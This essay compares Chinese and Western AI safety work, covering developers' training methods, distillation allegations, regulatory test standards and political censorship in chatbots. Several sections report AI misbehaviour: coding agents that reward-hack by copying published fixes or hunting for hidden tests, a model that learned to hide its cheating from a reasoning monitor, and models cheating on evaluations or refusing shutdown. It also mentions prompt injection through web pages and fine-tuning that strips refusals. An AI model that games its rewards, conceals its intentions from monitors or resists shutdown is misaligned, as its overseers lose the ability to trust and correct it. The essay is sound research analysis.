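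OpenAI's August 2025 report on its open-weight model gpt-oss explains safety testing better than safety training. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological and chemical material out of the pretraining data and taught the model to reason about written safety policies before answering, but it did not publish the training data or the graders. The report also describes an unusual test in which OpenAI staff fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker with the weights might. OpenAI reported that even this version stayed below the "High" capability level in its internal policy. Engineers in Beijing could learn from the report what to test for, but they would have to design most of the safety training themselves.

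A gap in a report doesn't prove that a developer did nothing. The model card for Z.ai's later model, *GLM-5.3*, gives benchmark scores and instructions for running the model, but doesn't mention safety data or refusals. Two articles describe safety work that the card leaves out. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed the release of the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation.

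### Reward hacking

Chinese and Western developers both have a strong commercial reason to solve reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the task its developers intended. Safety researchers see it as a small example of a system pursuing the wrong goal. It is also a product defect, because a coding assistant that hacks its reward scores well in training and then fails to fix customers' bugs.

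Z.ai ran into the problem with GLM-5.2. According to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*, the model downloaded solutions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and searched the file system for hidden tests, doing both more often than its predecessor. Z.ai responded with a two-stage check in which rules flag suspicious actions and a language model then judges the intent behind them. If the language model decides that an action is cheating, the system blocks it and returns a dummy response, and the attempt continues.

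For GLM-5.3, Z.ai also needed a way to catch bad graders without reading each one, because automated agents built many of the training tasks. It had each grader written without access to the reference solution. Baseten, a company that hosts AI models, describes three checks that each grader then had to pass. The grader had to reward a known correct solution, give no reward to an agent that had done nothing, and give no reward for unfinished work.

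Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, found the same kind of cheating while training its MiMo models. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes agents that looked up a published fix instead of working one out from the bug report. Xiaomi's engineers turned these cases into training examples in which the model reflects on its faulty reasoning, revises that step and continues correctly. They added the examples during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and reported that this improved alignment. They also screened the training tasks for loopholes and audited the model's behaviour throughout. DeepSeek has also worked on reward hacking in agents, according to an October 2026 entry in Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*.

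OpenAI had published similar work by then. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used one language model to read a second model's reasoning and flag cheating on coding tasks. When they trained the second model with a penalty for flagged reasoning, it learned to cheat without revealing its plans there. Z.ai's system blocks the action instead of penalising the reasoning, which may avoid some of the problem. But an action that gets past the filter can earn the full reward, so training could still favour less obvious cheating.

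It is hard to tell how much of this work the Chinese teams borrowed. They may have read OpenAI's paper, but they also faced the problem themselves. Coding agents in any country have tools, internet access and a test that returns pass or fail, so they tend to find the same shortcuts. The remedies also differ in their details. Z.ai blocked actions during training, while Xiaomi added corrected examples beforehand. We would expect this if engineers had solved a common problem separately, perhaps with some ideas from each other's papers.

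These remedies are far from complete. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), in which Shanghai AI Laboratory applies its risk framework to current models, found that reward hacking by agents persisted at a significant rate and that reminding the agents to behave safely gave only superficial protection.

Training with a grader that the model cannot cheat may teach it a dangerous skill more effectively. Z.ai deliberately rewarded GLM-5.3 for finding security flaws. Its score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can go beyond finding flaws and attack hardened software, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says that Z.ai had not intended such a large increase. The model and its predecessor had the same base, so the whole gain came from post-training. Preventing reward hacking helps a developer get the behaviour it rewards, but the developer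 still has to decide whether that behaviour is safe.

### Whether distillation carries refusals along

A developer can train a model on another model's answers instead of following a shared recipe. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this with Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

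| Developer | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic | What Anthropic says the developer wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against rubrics, and inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, and the use and coordination of tools |

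Anthropic says it identified the developers from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence, and Anthropic used the announcement to argue for export controls on chips. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a congressional committee. Moonshot's denial over Kimi K3 was a response to later accusations.

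MiniMax accounts for about four fifths of the exchanges in the three alleged campaigns, and DeepSeek for about 1%, or 150,000. DeepSeek used far more examples, roughly 800,000, to turn small Qwen and Llama models into reasoning models in 2025. If Anthropic's numbers are right, the 150,000 exchanges could have helped DeepSeek with particular tasks, but they would be a small part of a large model's post-training.

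For safety, the subjects of the collected answers matter more than their volume. Millions of answers about coding and tool use would give a developer very few refusals to copy. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, almost half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours, which suggests that MiniMax wanted the latest capabilities. DeepSeek's alleged use of Claude as a grader could have transmitted more of Anthropic's views, because Claude's judgments would have become rewards. But DeepSeek would have written the rubrics, and Anthropic does not claim that the rubrics concerned safety.

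Anthropic writes that models produced by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep its safeguards. It cites no experiment, but in an earlier one, training on another model's answers weakened a model's existing refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, took a version of Meta's Llama 2 that refused harmful requests and trained it further on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions with answers from an OpenAI model. The share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer rose from 0.3% to 16.1%, even though the training data was meant only to make a model helpful.

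Refusals could also pass from one model to another through answers about unrelated subjects. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and trained a second copy of the original model on those lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect generally did not appear when the two models had different starting weights. Chinese developers don't have Claude's starting weights, so their models are unlikely to pick up its refusals by training on code it wrote.

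Distillation works under better conditions when a company uses its own models as teachers. Z.ai trained GLM-5 for one goal after another, and later stages could damage what the model had learned earlier. As a final step, the engineers restored the lost skills by using versions of the model from the earlier stages as teachers. Refusals could survive in the same way if one of those teachers had them. DeepSeek used a related method to merge its specialist models into V4. The student model generated its own answers, and at each word or word fragment the team compared the student's probabilities for every possible continuation with the teacher's. A customer who collects Claude's answers gets only the finished text, which contains much less information than those probabilities.

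DeepSeek credits this method partly to Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up that published an account of it in 2025. This is another case of a Western training technique reaching China quickly, and again the effect on safety depends on how the adopter uses it.

### Whether cheap methods spread and costly ones do not

Cost could explain much of this pattern. DPO needs no reward model, GRPO needs no critic, and safety datasets are free to download. Grading by models reduces the need for human labour, and *DeepSeek-V4* reports that DeepSeek's new graders work well with only a small number of human annotations. All of these methods save money, and developers in several countries have adopted them.

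A test like OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning of gpt-oss is harder to copy because it requires specialists in biology and cybersecurity, a lot of computing power and a willingness to build a dangerous version of one's own product. DeepSeek acknowledged in *Nature* that others could weaken R1's protections by training it further, but it did not report a comparable test of how dangerous the result would be.

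But developers will evidently pay for safety work, even when it is expensive, if it improves the product or satisfies a regulator. To deal with reward hacking, Z.ai built a monitoring system, automated graders and checks on those graders, which took skilled staff and computing power. It had good reason to do so, because cheating was spoiling its training runs. DeepSeek's 106,000 labelled safety examples also cost money, and Chinese law gives the operator of a public chatbot a reason to invest in classifying content.

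A safety method that is cheap but brings little commercial benefit would be a useful test. Alignment pretraining is a good candidate. Tice and colleagues added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of the training data. On questions that offered a choice between a safe action and one such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown, their base model chose the bad action 9% of the time, down from 45%. On other questions, for which they had written no documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Most of the benefit remained when they added the documents only in the last tenth of the base model's training, so a developer would not have to restart training. Scores for general ability fell by at most four percentage points.

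Xiaomi's corrected examples resemble this method, since they also add good behaviour to the data before post-training. But they concern cheating on coding tasks, where better behaviour also makes a better product. If a commercial developer, Chinese or Western, added documents about deception or shutdown to the training data of a model it sells, that would be stronger evidence that safety methods that need few resources spread on their own. The research is recent, so the lack of a clear Chinese example does not yet show that these methods have failed to spread.

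The opposite test is whether a developer takes a costly measure without an obvious reward. Z.ai's decision to delay the GLM-5.3 weights by two weeks comes closest, but the company kept selling access to the model through its coding subscription during the delay, so waiting probably cost it little.

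## What do the Chinese and Western governments ask developers to guard against?

China's rules for public chatbots help explain DeepSeek's 106,000 labelled safety prompts. They specify which answers are unacceptable, how many questions a company should test and how many failures are allowed. American and European rules for the most capable models address rarer and much larger harms and leave most of the testing method to the developer.

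### The Chinese duties

The basic regulation is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued with six other agencies in July 2023. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination, deal fairly in business, respect individual rights and be reasonably transparent and reliable. Zhang and colleagues explain that Article 17 also requires providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to register the model and pass a security assessment before launch.

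TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, turned these principles into tests with pass marks in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) (TC260-003). The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025, kept most of them and took effect in November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, and its American translators doubt that the government can enforce the stricter parts in such a competitive industry. But its introduction says that it supports registration, so a company that wants to launch a chatbot has good reason to follow it. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped to draft it, alongside a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

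Both documents list the same 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Number of risks | What the group covers | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, harm to national security or the national image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, false and harmful information, other illegal content | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health, other | 50 |
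| Commercial violations | 5 | Intellectual property, business ethics, trade secrets, unfair competition, other | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Physical or mental health, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy, personal information, other | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medicine and finance | 20 |

*Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that some of these concerns are familiar internationally, including algorithmic bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. A Western company's lawyers would recognise most of the concerns listed below the table's top row.

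### One model's route to launch

Suppose a Chinese company wants to launch a chatbot. The company and its scores are invented, but the requirements come from the two documents.

1. The company samples each source of training data before and after collecting from it. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", it has to reject the source. Staff then read at least 4,000 items of each type of data, of which 96% should be clean, and software checks at least a tenth of the whole, of which 98% should be clean.
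2. During training, engineers treat the safety of the model's answers as one of the main measures of quality. The standard suggests fine-tuning on labelled safety data, and a reviewer has to approve every item of such data.
3. Testers write at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, draw at least 1,000 at random and check the model's answers. At least 90% must be free of every listed risk. The company's model gives 70 bad answers, so it scores 93% and passes.
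4. Testers also write at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, and draw 300 from each set. The model should refuse at least 285 of the questions in the refusal set (95%) and at most 15 in the other (5%). It correctly refuses 290, but it also refuses 24 questions that it should have answered. That is 8%, so it fails and the engineers have to retrain it.
5. Once the model passes, the company submits an assessment report and registers. Under TC260-003, a report on an in-house assessment needs signatures from the company's legal representative, the person responsible for the safety assessment and the person responsible for its legal part.
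6. After launch, staff monitor the service and suspend users who repeatedly enter prohibited content. They update the test questions every month and a library of at least 10,000 keywords every week. The company has to assess the model again after an important update.

The 2025 standard sets the 90% pass mark in its main text. It gives the two refusal rates only in an appendix marked "for reference", although TC260-003 had listed them as requirements. The claim that Chinese law demands a 95% refusal rate is therefore slightly too strong.

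The questions that the model should answer must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a model that refuses every political question will fail. The developer has to teach it acceptable answers, which is harder than teaching it to decline.

The 90% average can also hide a complete failure on one subject. If a bank of 2,000 questions contains the minimum of 50 about separatism, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model that got all 25 wrong would lose only 2.5 percentage points and could still pass. Regulators would presumably object to such a model even if it passed the written test.

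Frontier risks are even easier to miss. TC260-003 told providers to be careful with AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to malware and to biological and chemical weapons. It included no test for these risks, and the 2025 standard drops the instruction. A company could classify a test question about nerve gas under terrorism or harm to health, but it can meet the 2025 standard without asking one. If developers tend to improve what they measure, this standard gives them a reason to guard against defamation and separatism but very little reason to guard against help with weapons.

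### What American and European rules cover

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so the main binding rules on frontier risks come from states. Zhang and colleagues compare California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, with New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks. The two texts are nearly identical, but New York can fine developers up to $3 million for repeated violations, while California's maximum is $1 million.

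The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers similar ground. It is voluntary, but a company that follows it can use it to demonstrate compliance with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. (How far those duties reach Chinese companies is a separate question.)

| | China's 2025 standard | California and New York laws | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main harms | 31 risks, mostly in what the model says | Catastrophes from misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and from loss of control | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation |
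| Who sets the thresholds | The government | The developer | The developer, in a format the code prescribes |
| What the developer does | Tests the model's answers and registers before launch | Publishes and follows a safety framework | Adopts a safety framework before launch |

The American and European texts include none of the political offences on the Chinese list. They also leave out most of its ordinary harms, such as defamation and copyright infringement, which other Western laws cover. More importantly, they set no pass mark. A developer in California could set lenient thresholds and comply with much of the law by publishing and following them. The European code is stricter about structure, since a developer must define at least one capability tier that no current model has reached and estimate when its models might reach it.

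The rules also differ in how quickly a developer must report incidents. California allows 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The European code allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. In China, TC260 issued separate emergency guidelines in September 2025, with four levels of severity and ten categories of incident, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models.

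Voluntary company policies cover much of what the American laws omit, but companies can rewrite those policies. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. Zhang and colleagues argue that this strengthens the case for putting such commitments into law.

Chinese rules leave even more to developers on frontier risks. ChinAI, citing an interview with the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute in Beijing, reports that frontier developers are not required to do regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The system relies mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government." This contrasts strangely with the weekly keyword updates. Chinese companies have detailed instructions for preventing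 insults to national heroes but almost none for testing whether their models can break into a power grid.

### Whether the Chinese threat model is changing

TC260 has published three versions of a broader document on AI risk, which is easier to compare with Western safety policies. The document is non-binding advice from a standards committee. The first version, *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, came out in September 2024. According to Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law, cited in OhmyNews' Korean commentary *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, it concentrated on risks inherent in AI and risks from its use.

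Version 2.0, released a year later, added wider social effects, such as those on employment and ethics. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes its finer risk categories and new principles for grading them. Version 2.0 also made preventing loss of control a governing principle and warned that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Sheehan and Singer saw the new version as a sign of growing concern about loss of control and the misuse of open-source models (*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, 2025).

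TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. It worked with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, according to the official announcement, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The new version deals separately with agents and robots. Under it, operators should give each agent an identity and only the permissions it needs, have a person approve high-risk actions, and revoke the agent's credentials when it goes out of service. OhmyNews reports that the document also analyses cases in which models cheated on evaluations or refused to shut down. American safety researchers worry about the same behaviour, so the two threat models have moved closer on this subject.

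But version 3.0 added these dangers to a much longer list. OhmyNews found that the list also includes threats to the state's ideology, "cognitive warfare", the loss of cultural diversity and limits on carbon emissions. One clause classes supply disruption caused by other countries' export controls as a risk inherent in AI, which makes American chip policy a safety problem in this document. Researchers would find strong convergence if they counted only the Western concerns that appear in the document, but less if they measured what share of the list the two sides have in common.

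Different officials also emphasise different parts of the list. The day after the release, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, asked about warnings from American AI researchers, called for safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control" (ETV Bharat, *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks*, 2026). The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, described six major risks in an article for domestic readers, summarised in HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*. Political security came first, followed by cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, foreign monopoly of technology, strain on social governance and changes in warfare. He did not include loss of control or biological weapons among the six.

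When discussing cyberattacks, Chen names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Officials in Washington have similar fears about what such models can do, but for Chen the danger comes from abroad. A government that fears foreign models may strengthen the defences of its power stations and banks without placing new restrictions on its own developers. Two governments can therefore agree about a harm and still make different demands of the companies that build the models.

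Biological risk gets less consistent official attention. In November 2025 China's State Council Information Office published a paper on arms control that warned about AI and chemicals with both civilian and military uses, but its sections on biological, nuclear and cyber issues did not mention AI. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* suggests that the paper singled out chemicals because China had recently co-hosted an international workshop on AI and chemical safety and wanted to draw attention to it. Other Chinese government bodies have mentioned AI's biological and nuclear dangers.

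### From lists of risks to tests

A new item in a guidance document doesn't require a company to do anything. Tests are more informative. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, runs the most regular official ones, and companies choose whether to take part.

CAICT has announced frontier tests before, in an April 2024 benchmark that included items on whether models sought power or showed hostility to humanity. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* reports that the update CAICT published a year later covered only hallucination, meaning invented facts. CAICT did run serious misuse tests in 2025, on 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. Plain-language requests for attack code gave non-experts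 working code in 32.7% of attempts. Under more advanced attacks, the models refused less than 40% of the time.

CAICT published these results in November 2025 with a long report on AI safety. The report ranks risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rates loss of control over future human-level AI as "medium-low priority" because the harm, though very severe, is unlikely soon. Many Western researchers would dispute that likelihood, but the method is ordinary risk management, and the report does recommend monitoring and technical preparation. It also finds that Chinese and foreign benchmarks have overlapping testing approaches, although foreign tests emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions while Chinese ones emphasise compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

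Less than three months later, in February 2026, CAICT released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0. It added a frontier-safety dimension that covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, along with new tests for agents and for industries such as energy and finance. CAICT planned to test only part of this list in the first half of 2026. AI Safety in China reports that the early results concerned agents running on users' devices. These agents seldom produced harmful content, but many struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. It was unclear when CAICT would test for deception or loss of control and publish the results. So far, the new dimension is better evidence of CAICT's priorities than of its testing practice, given what happened to the power-seeking items from 2024.

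Shared research probably contributed to the change. The CAICT report that ChinAI summarised in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report* cites a German-based team's work on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), an international list of security flaws in language models and Stanford University's AI Index. Staff of the industry and public security ministries helped write the report, so foreign research reaches people who help to write Chinese policy. But the incidents of 2026 gave them separate reasons to worry, and we can't tell from the citations how much the research and the incidents each contributed.

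### Whether content duties crowd out other safety work

The evidence for crowding out is mainly what people in the industry say. The laboratories that Graylin and colleagues found to treat safety as compliance also consider the existing rules burdensome. Contacts close to the regulators said that in practice safety meant security and control of information, with little attention to weapons. Several people also said that American chip restrictions left less computing power for testing. They may be right, but they had an interest in saying so because they wanted more chips.

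These interviews show that content comes first, but not that companies would test for frontier risks if the content duties disappeared. In 2024, twenty AI companies, most of them outside China, promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. Zhang and colleagues report that eight had not done so. Those eight included all three Chinese signatories but also companies that China's content rules do not govern, so cost and competition can discourage this work even where those rules do not apply. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber skills while subject to the content rules, although it has not published the results.

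A large company can probably read a thousand test answers in a few days. But monitoring the service, reviewing every item of safety data and updating the question banks take continuing work, which would be a greater burden for a start-up. I expect crowding out to be worst at small companies, but nobody seems to have published the staffing figures needed to check this.

Zhang and colleagues argue the opposite. They think regulators could extend the content rules' existing system of pre-launch assessment, continuous monitoring and numerical pass marks to catastrophic risks. Much of it would transfer. The CAC could use its registration process to demand new results, and developers have staff who know how to write hostile prompts, sample answers and retrain a model that fails.

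The pass mark would not work for tests of dangerous capabilities. A service that gives bad answers to 10% of questions about discrimination has a quality problem, but if a model gives useful help in 10% of conversations about making a pathogen, an attacker can keep asking until it helps. Single questions are also a poor way to measure what an agent can do over several hours on a computer network. Because users can remove an open-weight model's refusals, regulators would need a test of what it can do without them, like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

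China's response to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread rapidly there in early 2026, shows how quickly its existing institutions can respond to a new problem. The industry ministry issued a warning through its vulnerability database on 5 February. In March the national cybersecurity response team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make the agent leak data and that the agent could misread what its user wanted. Regulators restricted OpenClaw's use in government agencies and state-owned companies, and TC260 drafted a guide to installing, running and removing it safely. However, officials did not need a new threat model to act, because deleted emails and stolen data are familiar security problems.

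TC260's plans follow the same pattern. In March 2026 it set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who told the group's first meeting to anticipate frontier risks and explore international recognition of test results. The committee's priorities for the year, published in April, included agent safety, guardrails, data protection and humanlike chatbots, but not biological weapons or loss of control as separate subjects. The argument for redirection is therefore fairly convincing for agents and cybersecurity, where Chinese institutions have already started redirecting their work. It remains a proposal for the other frontier risks, where the clearest sign of progress would be a standard requiring developers to test for dangerous capabilities before registering a model.

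## Is political censorship the same technique with a different target?

A Chinese developer has to stop its chatbot from helping with explosives and from endorsing independence for Taiwan, and one team can use the same training methods and filters for both jobs. On the view that censorship and safety training are one technique with different targets, the same methods would produce both a refusal to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square and a refusal to help make a weapon.

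"Machinery" could mean the training method, or the parts of the network that produce a refusal. The claim is well supported for the training method. There is much less evidence about the parts of the network, and it differs from model to model.

### Where political control can act

A developer can choose what text a model reads in pretraining, teach it what to say in post-training, or run a filter that blocks questions and deletes answers. Users who get no answer can't tell which of these caused it. Researchers sometimes can, because a filter stays on the developer's servers, while the effects of training are in the weights and remain when the model is run elsewhere.

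DeepSeek runs a filter of this kind. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an audit that sent 646 sensitive topics in Mandarin to R1 through DeepSeek's own service. The service sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. Colville, in *_China_Chatbot_26*, notes that DeepSeek's website often responds to questions about Tiananmen by suggesting a change of subject, while a copy of the model running elsewhere gives a longer answer that follows the government's priorities.

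The longer answer must come from the weights. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) studies it using 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and American models did not consider unsafe. The second condition helps separate political censorship from ordinary safety refusals. OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of an existing collection of China-related prompts, because many of them also asked for something harmful. On the *R1dacted* prompts, R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China 97% of the time and refused outright the rest of the time. In both cases, it skipped the reasoning that it normally writes before answering.

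This behaviour most likely comes from post-training. DeepSeek built R1 and V3 on the same pretrained model, but V3 censored only 13% of a set of prompts that R1 censored. Picking prompts this way exaggerates the gap, but on 86 of 96 topics, R1 also censored more than 90% of a fresh set of questions. Naseh and colleagues also added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples and trained a small Qwen model on the mixture. It then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, with little effect on its reasoning scores. They used ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which developers everywhere use to teach refusals.

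Pretraining data can add a slant that no developer intended. Osmonbekov (2026), in the *Fortune* article *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, describes a *Nature* study in which researchers further trained Meta's Llama 2 on 6,400 Chinese state-scripted news items. Its answers were then friendlier to Beijing than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Chinese regulators also pay attention to pretraining data. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, quote an official account of a 2025 enforcement campaign in which the developer Baichuan stopped using "questionable data sources".

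Reasoning models give regulators more text to worry about, because users can often read the reasoning as well as the answer. ChinAI reports that CAICT and Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, jointly tested the full-size R1 and found that 6% of its reasoning processes involved sensitive categories. CAICT called this a "new type of content security risk". The figure depends on the prompts and on what counts as sensitive, so it isn't comparable with refusal rates from other studies. OpenAI's researchers were also monitoring model reasoning that year, but they were looking for signs of cheating rather than forbidden content.

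When R1 skips its reasoning on a political question, it leaves no reasoning text to inspect. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found that skipping was correlated with certain kinds of refusal in a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 but did little to cause them. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) linked skipping to a measurable signal inside a smaller version.

### What the models refuse

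Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually 100 times each. In Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's about 36%, Baidu's 32% and ChatGLM, an early model from Z.ai, 10%. The non-Chinese models refused between 0% and 2.8%. Where the model came from mattered more than the language of the question, but the reverse should have been true if Chinese training text were the whole explanation. The gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models also narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions.

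ChatGLM was the only Chinese model in the study from before the 2023 rules took effect, and it refused least. This fits the idea that regulation drives the refusals, but ChatGLM also had academic origins, and Pan and Xu don't claim to have shown a cause. They compiled the questions in June 2023, so the study can't account for subjects that became sensitive later.

A high refusal rate could also just mean that a model is cautious about everything. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, dealt with this by changing only the setting of a request. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and set otherwise identical versions in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place. These are the refusal rates in English:

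| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi) | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models (two GPTs, Claude, Gemini) | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When researchers substituted Chinese cities, it pointed the user to official channels. A model trained only to prevent physical harm should not respond differently depending on the city, since a recipe for explosives is as dangerous in Toronto as in Beijing.

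The Chinese models also refused requests to help mobilise people more often than requests to express a view (60% versus 33%). Even when the mobilisation supported the government, they refused 54% of the time. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors left up much criticism but removed posts that could mobilise people.

Liu and colleagues also compared 58 political requests with 58 other harmful requests of similar severity. The gap between Chinese and American models' refusal rates was 18 percentage points larger on the political requests. But with so few models, chance could easily produce that difference (p = 0.24), and the difference disappeared when the team left out GPT-4o and Gemini. National averages are therefore weak evidence of a political target, much weaker than the experiment with place names.

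### Whether the two kinds of refusal share parts of the network

As a network processes a prompt, it produces long lists of numbers, and similar prompts tend to produce similar patterns. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) estimates the pattern that distinguishes politically sensitive prompts from ordinary ones and compares it with the pattern that distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. The comparison gives 1 if the two patterns match and 0 if they are unrelated.

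The scores stayed close to 0 in small models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Microsoft and the Chinese company 01.AI. Z.ai's GLM-4 was the exception, scoring 0.93 in an early part of the network with one set of political prompts but only 0.16 with a broader set.

Most of these models represent "this is political" and "this is dangerous" separately, which is unsurprising because the subjects are different. Both representations could still trigger the same refusal mechanism. Frank found a hint of this in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, where interfering with the harm pattern also changed the model's political refusals. He found no such link in the DeepSeek and Microsoft models.

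*How Alignment Routes* (2026), a follow-up to Frank's study, likewise treats recognising sensitive content and turning that recognition into a refusal as separate steps. 01.AI's model seems to recognise political content without acting on it. Its internal patterns differ between political and ordinary prompts, but it refused none of the political prompts in English.

This evidence warrants some caution because Frank is the sole author, works for a company and studied models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. His first estimate for 01.AI's model, from eight pairs of harm prompts, was 0.83 instead of 0.06. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) also argues that one pattern doesn't capture everything about refusal, so two patterns can look unrelated while the refusals overlap elsewhere. We don't yet know how much the two kinds of refusal share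 in the large models that most people use.

### Changing the political target

Developers can change a model's political behaviour without building a new model. In 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained R1 to remove its political censorship and released the result as R1-1776. Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and trained the model on 40,000 prompts about them. Naseh and colleagues tried all 10,030 of their prompts on R1-1776 and found that it censored none. The retrained model kept R1's performance on reasoning tests.

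The new answers were not always right. GPT-4.1 compared them with answers that the researchers had obtained from the original R1, and rated R1-1776 more accurate in only 42% of cases. In one answer, R1-1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. Perplexity had trained the model to answer, which is easier than making sure that its answers are accurate.

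R1-1776 is good evidence that a developer can remove political censorship while keeping the model's abilities. It would be better evidence that political censorship and harm refusals are separate targets if we also knew how often the model refused weapons requests before and after. This is worth checking because Qi and colleagues found that training Llama 2 on harmless instructions weakened its existing refusals. *Refusal Steering* (2025) comes closer to showing a clean separation. It reports fewer political refusals in a Qwen model after an intervention that deliberately left harm refusals alone, though it acknowledges that similar methods could in theory affect those too.

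The small models that DeepSeek itself distilled from R1 inherited its reasoning skill but not most of its stock political answers. They censored at most 0.3% of Naseh and colleagues' prompts. DeepSeek may not have intended this.

### Slanted answers

Those small models look much less free in Chinese. Frank tested the 7-billion-parameter one, and human reviewers classed 78% of its 32 answers as propaganda and none as refusals. The slant may have come from Alibaba's Qwen model, which DeepSeek had used as the starting point. An older Qwen model of the same size scored 94% for propaganda. But Z.ai's GLM-4 scored 0%, and reviewers rated 88% of its answers accurate, so Chinese developers don't all produce the same slant.

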